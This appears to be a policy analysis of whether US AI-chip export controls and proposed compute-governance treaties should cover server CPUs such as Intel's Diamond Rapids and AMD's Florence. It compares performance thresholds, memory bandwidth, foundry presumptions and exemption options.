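MIRI argues that the treaty can work even if some countries never sign, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect projects elsewhere. Such a coalition could stop supplying new CPUs as well as GPUs, but it could not take back the Xeons that Intel has already sold.

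### A small group running an open-weight model for harm

A small group can easily gather enough hardware. One server with two 6980Ps running DeepSeek-R1 produces about 1.3 million tokens a day, enough to work through many questions about malware or pathogens. A cheap used server can run a smaller model.

CPUs add little to the danger, however, because the group could just as easily use a few GPUs. Even MIRI's treaty would let it keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Under the same assumptions as before, these would produce about 43,000 tokens per second with a 70B model. The same limit allows at most 77 average Xeon servers, which would produce about 14,000, so a group that wanted the most output without declaring anything would choose the GPUs.

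No plausible rule about chips would stop this group. Scher and colleagues write that it is not feasible to prevent people from using models whose weights developers have already released, so they try to prevent large modifications instead. Other measures have to come earlier, when a developer decides whether to release a dangerous model, or later, when the group tries to buy materials or attack a computer. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban possessing systems with precursor traits, which would make it possible to punish the group if the police found it.

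### Was compute governance ever meant to cover this?

One reply to all these examples is that they fall outside the policy's aim. Sastry, Heim and colleagues focused on model development and wanted to leave non-AI computers alone. The MIRI draft likewise aims to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, and states that controls on running models "would require more invasive measures". On this view, a Xeon that runs a chatbot is not a failure of compute governance.

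The reply is convincing for a treaty about training, but it fits American export policy less well. Officials cited the running of models when they justified the remote-access rule, and the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 target memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. A policy that tries to limit how much AI a rival can use has to consider the rival's CPUs.

The opposing view is that better algorithms will gradually make every limit based on computing power ineffective, whatever chip is used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, again assuming a 100-day run.

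| Years from now | Operations needed | Average Xeon servers | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 290 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1,200 | 97 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 410 | 32 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 140 | 11 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 46 | 4 |

The number of H100s needed drops below the treaty's limit of 16 during the third year, and the number of Xeon servers needed drops below 77 about a year later. More efficient algorithms therefore open the gap for GPUs before CPUs. A single invention can speed this up. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress.

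LawAI, a research institute for AI law, accepts that limits on training compute can become obsolete and recommends updating them. Lowering a limit works for a while, but each reduction makes it apply to more companies and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and would not want such monitoring even if it worked. They propose restricting research into better algorithms, which is far more controversial than counting chips.

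Limits on training also don't count the computing power used when a model answers. Reasoning models use more of it by writing long chains of intermediate steps, and users can use more by running many attempts and keeping the best. Scattered servers can run separate attempts independently, but a long chain of reasoning takes too long on a slow CPU. At 14.7 tokens per second, DeepSeek-R1 needs 34 minutes to write 30,000 tokens.

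How much this matters depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance would also have to cover running models once AI could substantially automate its own development. Reason reports that Sanders and Casar already describe current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. If that is right, the treaty's exemption for small clusters looks much less safe than it did a year ago. Sixteen H100s can produce 3.7 billion tokens a day with a 70B model, and 77 Xeon servers can produce about 1.2 billion.

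## Will faster CPUs come under AI chip controls?

If 3A090, the US control-list entry for advanced AI chips, covers CPUs and its thresholds stay fixed, more server CPUs will exceed them with each generation. Intel's largest CPU of 2027 should exceed the upper threshold of 4,800 at any clock speed Intel is likely to choose, and the average new Xeon will probably exceed it between 2028 and 2033. A separate rule for chip factories already covers many Chinese-designed server CPUs, however slow they are at AI arithmetic.

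### The largest server CPUs since 2023

Intel (2026) has announced that Diamond Rapids, its next big Xeon, will have up to 256 cores and an "enhanced" version of AMX, Intel's matrix engine. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives an expected release date in the second half of 2027. Intel has not published the chip's clock speeds or the number of operations AMX will perform per cycle, so the table uses the 6980P's values for both. For AMD's future chips, it uses the clock speed of the EPYC 9965. Asterisks mark assumed or leaked values.

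| Processor | Year | Cores | All-core clock (GHz) | 8-bit operations per core per cycle | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8480+ | 2023 | 56 | 3.0 | 2,048 | 2,753 |
| Intel Xeon 8592+ | 2023 | 64 | 2.9 | 2,048 | 3,041 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 2024 | 128 | 3.2 | 2,048 | 6,711 |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | 2027 | 256 | 3.2* | 2,048* | 13,422 |
| AMD EPYC 9754 | 2023 | 128 | 3.1 | 128 | 406 |
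| AMD EPYC 9965 | 2024 | 192 | 3.35 | 256 | 1,317 |
| AMD EPYC "Venice" | 2026 | 256 | 3.35* | 256* | 1,756 |
| AMD EPYC "Florence" | 2028 | 288* | 3.35* | 256 to 2,048* | 1,976 to 15,807 |

Intel's total processing performance (TPP) rose 2.4-fold between the 8480+ and the 6980P, almost entirely because of extra cores. The core count rose 2.29-fold and the clock speed 1.07-fold, while the AMX rate per core per clock cycle stayed the same. Diamond Rapids doubles the cores again. If "enhanced" means a wider matrix engine as well as new number formats, TPP could double once more, to about 26,800.

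AMD's scores grew for more varied reasons. From the EPYC 9754 to the 9965, more cores raised the score by a factor of 1.5, higher clock speeds by a factor of 1.08, and wider vector circuits by a factor of 2.

The 6980P's tier depends on which clock speed an exporter uses, but Diamond Rapids would avoid this ambiguity because its 256 cores reach 4,800 TPP at only 1.15 GHz. At 3.2 GHz, the chip would have 85 percent of an H100's TPP. It would take 895 of them to exceed the 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule, compared with 758 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* cites a leak about a 512-core version due a few months after launch. That version would have a higher TPP than an H100 even at 2 GHz.

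### AMD and the shared x86 matrix instructions

AMD and Intel have agreed on common matrix instructions for x86 processors, the AI Compute Extensions (ACE), which AMD presents as a standard for everything from laptops to servers. TechSpot reports that Florence will be AMD's first server family with ACE, and AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) gives 2028 for that generation. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* reports that ACE is incompatible with AMX, that most of the ACE documentation's authors work for AMD, and that it is unclear when Intel's processors will support ACE.

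An ACE instruction takes two 512-bit vector registers and treats each as a 16-by-4 block of 8-bit numbers. It fills a 16-by-16 grid of results, each the sum of four products. The instruction therefore performs 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 multiply-accumulates, 16 times as many as an ordinary vector instruction.

XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't fix how much hardware a core must use to execute the instruction. A designer could build all 1,024 multipliers and start a new instruction every cycle, which would match AMX. A cheaper core could reuse its vector multipliers and fill the grid row by row, and its TPP would be no higher than without ACE.

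For Florence, this choice could change the TPP eightfold. Notebookcheck reports a leak that gives the chip up to 288 cores. Its TPP would then be about 1,976 with the smaller design and 15,807 with the full grid, which is almost exactly that of an H100. Another leak, in HotHardware's *AMD Zen 7 Leak Reveals Major IPC Gains And Huge Cache Upgrades*, suggests twice as many 8-bit integer operations per cycle as before. That would give a TPP of about 3,950, which falls in the lower tier if the logic dies cover no more than about 2,470 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware notes that AMD has not disclosed any core counts.

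XPU.pub expects the smaller design. An AMX unit takes up 12 percent of the area of a core and its nearest caches, while ACE should add only about 3 percent. XPU.pub also argues that a full grid would bring little extra speed, because the core must move results out one row at a time. This does slow down work on small matrices, but in a layer with 4,096 inputs, a program can add up the results of 1,024 ACE instructions in the same grid before moving anything out. AMD may still prefer to save the area, but large language models would benefit from the bigger design.

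### Arm and Chinese server CPUs

Arm designs often share one matrix unit among several cores, which XPU.pub considers the better approach because few programs keep a matrix unit busy all the time. Sharing also lowers TPP. For example, suppose a 128-core server CPU runs at 3 GHz and its matrix units, built for Arm's SME instructions, each perform 2,048 operations per cycle. Its TPP would be about 6,290 with one unit per core. With one unit for every eight cores, its TPP would be about 790, or 1,570 if the vector units also count, and either figure would keep it outside both tiers. An announcement that a server CPU has SME would therefore not be enough to determine its TPP.

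Chinese server CPUs are even harder to predict as a group. The LX2 in the LineShine supercomputer already scores 7,680, but China built it for a national project. T-Head's Yitian 710, a 128-core chip for Alibaba's cloud, scores about 420 at 3.2 GHz. A processor with 64 cores and two 256-bit vector units per core, roughly the class of Loongson's biggest server chips, scores about 140 at 2.2 GHz. T-Head and Loongson would have to add matrix engines to come close to 2,400.

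### When ordinary Xeons would cross the thresholds

Xeons with AMX have about 40 cores on average, by the estimate used for the installed stock, and the midpoint of their sales was around mid-2025. The largest Xeons went from 56 cores in early 2023 to a planned 256 in late 2027, a doubling about every 26 months. The next table projects the average core count of new AMX Xeons at that pace and at half that pace.

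| Clock speed used | Threshold | Average cores needed | Year if cores double every 26 months | Year if cores double every 52 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-core turbo, 3.0 GHz | 2,400 | 49 | 2026 | 2026 |
| All-core turbo, 3.0 GHz | 4,800 | 98 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Base clock, 2.0 GHz | 2,400 | 73 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Base clock, 2.0 GHz | 4,800 | 147 | 2029 | 2033 |

The slower pace seems more likely. Many companies buy small processors even when larger ones are available, and Tom's Hardware reports that Intel cancelled the version of Diamond Rapids with eight memory channels, leaving only the 16-channel platform. Buyers who want something smaller may stay with Xeon 6 until the generation after Diamond Rapids, Coral Rapids, which is due in 2028 according to the same leak.

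Some models below the top of the range already exceed 2,400. The 86-core Xeon 6787P scores about 2,820 at its base clock of 2.0 GHz. Assuming it uses two of the 6980P's three compute dies and both of its input and output dies, its total die area would be roughly 1,700 square millimetres. That gives a performance density of about 1.66, barely enough for the lower tier.

Diamond Rapids will make such cases common if Intel sells smaller versions. ServeTheHome describes a modular design whose largest chip has four blocks of 64 cores. At 2.29 GHz, a model with one full block would pass 2,400 and a model with two would pass 4,800. Intel stacks the core dies on top of dies that hold cache. This makes the package smaller but doesn't raise its official density, because BIS counts the area of every logic die.

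Buyers who need many cores but no matrix engine can choose Intel's 6970E+, a Clearwater Forest chip from 2026. Intel lists it with 192 efficiency cores and an all-core turbo of 3.0 GHz. If each core performs 128 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, the chip's total processing performance is about 590.

### Chips that BIS presumes to be controlled

A CPU can also come under control because of who designed it and how many transistors it has. Since January 2025, when a chip factory or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has presumed that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The exporter then needs any licence that an advanced AI chip would need, unless it can overcome the presumption.

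BIS did this because a factory can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be, but can much more easily check its manufacturing process and number of transistors. Contracts may forbid the factory from analysing the design, and a customer can have several modest dies packaged together elsewhere. BIS had earlier told factories to investigate designs with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds.

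The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or temporarily counts as "authorized" because it comes from Taiwan or certain allied countries and accepts extra reporting.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
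- A packaging company on a second approved list gives the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Officials estimate a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process, then adding the results. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a typical estimate for a 5-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors take up about 214 square millimetres. Large server CPUs have several times that much logic.

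CSET had warned that the old guidance would miss CPUs, which rarely contain high-bandwidth memory, and had asked BIS for a separate warning sign for them. The presumption largely solves that problem because it applies to chips with or without such memory. CPUs also benefit slightly from the change, since the higher limits apply only to chips without high-bandwidth memory.

The rule of November 2026 left many designers with only the first of the three routes, approval or authorization. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a designer can no longer use either transistor test if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that stay under the transistor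 limit.

### A Chinese server CPU made in Taiwan

T-Head's Yitian 710, for example, has no matrix engine, and its TPP of about 420 is less than a tenth of the upper threshold. TSMC makes the chip with a 5-nanometre process. When Alibaba announced it, the company said it had 60 billion transistors.

If T-Head ordered another batch today, US rules would apply even though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, because TSMC's factories depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule keeps the worldwide reach of this provision for advanced computing. The chip's 5-nanometre process would trigger the presumption. T-Head can't get onto the approved list or count as an authorized designer, because BIS excludes companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China from both. With 60 billion transistors, the chip would have failed the other two tests even before November.

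TSMC therefore needs a licence to ship the processors to China, and it probably won't get one. The case-by-case review of January 2026 does not help, because BIS still presumes denial when chips go to China from a third country instead of from the United States, according to the Federal Register. Shipping the order to an Alibaba subsidiary elsewhere would also require a licence. As Wise explains, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are.

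A smaller Chinese CPU, 200 square millimetres on the same process, would have about 28 billion transistors, so until this autumn TSMC could have packaged it in Taiwan, attested to the transistor count and shipped it without a licence. TSMC can no longer do this, even if the chip is only used in office servers.

Intel, by contrast, is on the approved list, so it can overcome the presumption for a 6980P, which scores up to 16 times as much as the Yitian. Whether the 6980P needs a licence then depends on whether 3A090 covers CPUs, a question that hardly matters any more for a Chinese designer.

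The presumption also affects designers with no link to China. A start-up in Singapore that wants TSMC to make a large server CPU now needs approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) extended the application deadline for designers from Taiwan and the allied countries to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant keeps its temporary status for only 180 days.

### Enforcing the text as it stands

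BIS could confirm the apparent meaning of 3A090 and apply its thresholds to CPUs. American companies would probably respond by making reduced versions of their CPUs for China, as CSET expects. Intel has already done this with its Gaudi accelerators and data-centre GPUs.

Intel's Alder Lake processors of 2021 are the precedent for disabling part of a CPU. They combined large cores that could run AVX-512 with small cores that could not, so Intel did not support AVX-512 on the chip. Some motherboard makers let users switch it on by turning off the small cores. Intel first blocked this with microcode and later disabled the circuits physically. Only the physical method is dependable for export control, because owners can load older microcode.

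Switching off AMX would be the only practical way to get Diamond Rapids below the upper threshold. Otherwise, Intel would have to cut the chip to about 91 cores at 3.2 GHz or run all 256 cores below 1.15 GHz. Without AMX, the full chip scores about 1,680 and would fall in the lower tier only if its logic covered less than about 525 square millimetres, which is impossible for a 256-core processor.

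This remedy might not be enough for a 512-core chip. At 3.2 GHz, its vector units alone would score about 3,360, which would put the chip in the lower tier if its logic covered no more than 2,100 square millimetres. Intel would then also have to lower the clock speed or remove some of the vector hardware that ordinary scientific programs use.

A version without AMX would also keep much of its value for AI, because memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text. Diamond Rapids can read up to 1.6 terabytes per second. For a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, this allows at most about 23 tokens per second, with or without AMX. Enforcement would therefore push Chinese buyers towards chips that are nearly as good at generating text but worse at training, which hardly anyone does on CPUs.

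### Exempting CPUs by name

The case for an exemption is largely economic. CSET notes that 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023 came from China and warns that controls could send some of that money to Chinese CPU designers, who would use it to develop better products. Even if BIS restricted only the fastest models, Chinese customers might fear losing access to the rest and switch in advance to Loongson, T-Head or HiSilicon, and the United States would then lose revenue and leverage.

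The 27 percent figure overstates the direct loss because it includes PC chips. CSET's own prediction about reduced versions also weakens the argument. If Intel can easily sell a Xeon without AMX, it keeps most of its server customers, since databases and websites don't need a matrix engine.

The fear of being cut off is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on how many chips BIS actually restricts. But the foundry rule has changed the consequences of that fear since CSET wrote. Chinese designers can no longer simply take their new orders to TSMC or Samsung, so their growth depends on what Chinese factories can make. That may slow the shift to domestic CPUs, but it could also send more of the money to Chinese factories, which the US is trying to hold back.

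CSET argues against an exemption on the grounds that it would give China more chips for running AI models and so free accelerators for training. An exemption wouldn't affect the Xeons already in China, but it could matter for future chips. A hundred thousand top-end Diamond Rapids processors would have the TPP of about 85,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 48,000. Most would be used for other work, but if 30 percent of that bandwidth were available for AI, it would equal the bandwidth of about 14,000 H100s.

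An exemption would also need a definition of a CPU. Every core in the LX2 runs ordinary Arm programs, so a simple exemption could cover a chip with more memory bandwidth than an H100. Accelerator designers would have a reason to add enough general-purpose cores to qualify. The exclusion in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is meant to prevent this by not covering GPUs and "similar" products. That wording would matter much more in 3A090, where it would determine whether a company needs a licence at all.

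If BIS chooses to control CPUs, CSET wants it to also look at the instruction sets and core designs that CPU makers license. Controls on finished Xeons would achieve less if a Chinese company could license an equally capable core design and have it manufactured. The foundry presumption now blocks much of this manufacturing outside China, but not within it.

### Raising or indexing the thresholds

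In the 1990s the government kept raising its speed limits for ordinary computers. BIS could do the same by moving the boundary between the two tiers from a TPP of 4,800 to, say, 14,000. The 6980P and Diamond Rapids would then fall in the lower tier, which has a lighter notification procedure. The H100 would remain in the upper tier by both its TPP and its density.

Raising the TPP boundary from 4,800 to 14,000 could let older accelerators out of the upper tier. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, just above the limit of 5.92. With the higher boundary, adding 18 square millimetres of cheap logic to the package would bring the chip below the density limit and out of the upper tier. This would not work under the present boundary, because chips with a TPP above 4,800 are in the upper tier whatever their density.

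Raising the thresholds automatically would also release accelerators from the controls. The TPP of Intel's largest CPU doubles roughly every two years. If BIS had raised the upper tier's TPP and density thresholds at that rate since late 2023, the H100 would fall below both in the spring of 2027. BIS could avoid this by indexing only a separate threshold for CPUs, but then it would again need to define a CPU.

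### Testing memory bandwidth or connections

A regulator concerned with running language models could control only chips that have both high memory bandwidth and high TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, set a precedent by making memory bandwidth one of the conditions for case-by-case review.

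A memory bandwidth threshold would need to be well above the bandwidth of today's CPUs to exclude the next generation. The threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second that the government used in April 2025 excludes the 6980P, but Diamond Rapids would exceed it. So would AMD's Venice, which Wccftech lists at up to 1,600 gigabytes per second. A threshold of 2,500 would exclude both and still cover the H100, the H20 and the LX2.

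The speed of a chip's connections is a poor way to separate CPUs from accelerators. Diamond Rapids has 128 lanes of PCIe 6, the standard link to network cards, storage and GPUs. Together they can carry about 1,000 gigabytes per second in each direction, or about 2,000 in total, while the 2022 interconnect test started at a total of 600. Such a test would catch big CPUs because they have room for many devices, even though ordinary servers rarely use those lanes to train a model together. To avoid this, BIS would have to count only links designed for joining processors, but companies can easily slow those down, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

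The table compares the options, using the all-core turbo for the 6980P and assuming that 3A090 otherwise covers CPUs. "Upper" and "lower" refer to the tiers of 3A090.

| Option | Xeon 6980P | Diamond Rapids | LX2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the present text | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Exempt CPUs by name | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the definition | Upper |
| Move the tier boundary to 14,000 | Lower | Lower | Depends on die area | Upper |
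| Also require 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Exempt | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Also require 2,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Exempt | Exempt | Upper | Upper |

However, a bandwidth condition for every chip would make the controls too narrow. Intel's Crescent Island, a GPU designed for running AI models, uses up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a cheaper type of memory common in laptops, instead of high-bandwidth memory. Chips like it might not be controlled at all if BIS set a minimum memory bandwidth of 2,500 gigabytes per second for controls to apply.

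The best option is probably for BIS to exempt a processor from 3A090 if it can start and run a server's operating system without another processor, has less than 2,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and has a performance density below 3.2. The 6980P would qualify, with a density of 2.9 at its all-core turbo. At the assumed clock speed, Diamond Rapids would qualify if its logic covers more than about 4,200 square millimetres. The LX2 and Crescent Island would not qualify. The licence requirement for military buyers would stay in place, and BIS would still have to specify the clock speed for calculating performance density.

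Such an exemption would let China buy more capacity for running models on CPUs. It would also need regular revision, because bandwidth and density rise with each generation. BIS is taking comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027, which gives Intel, AMD and their critics an early chance to raise the question.
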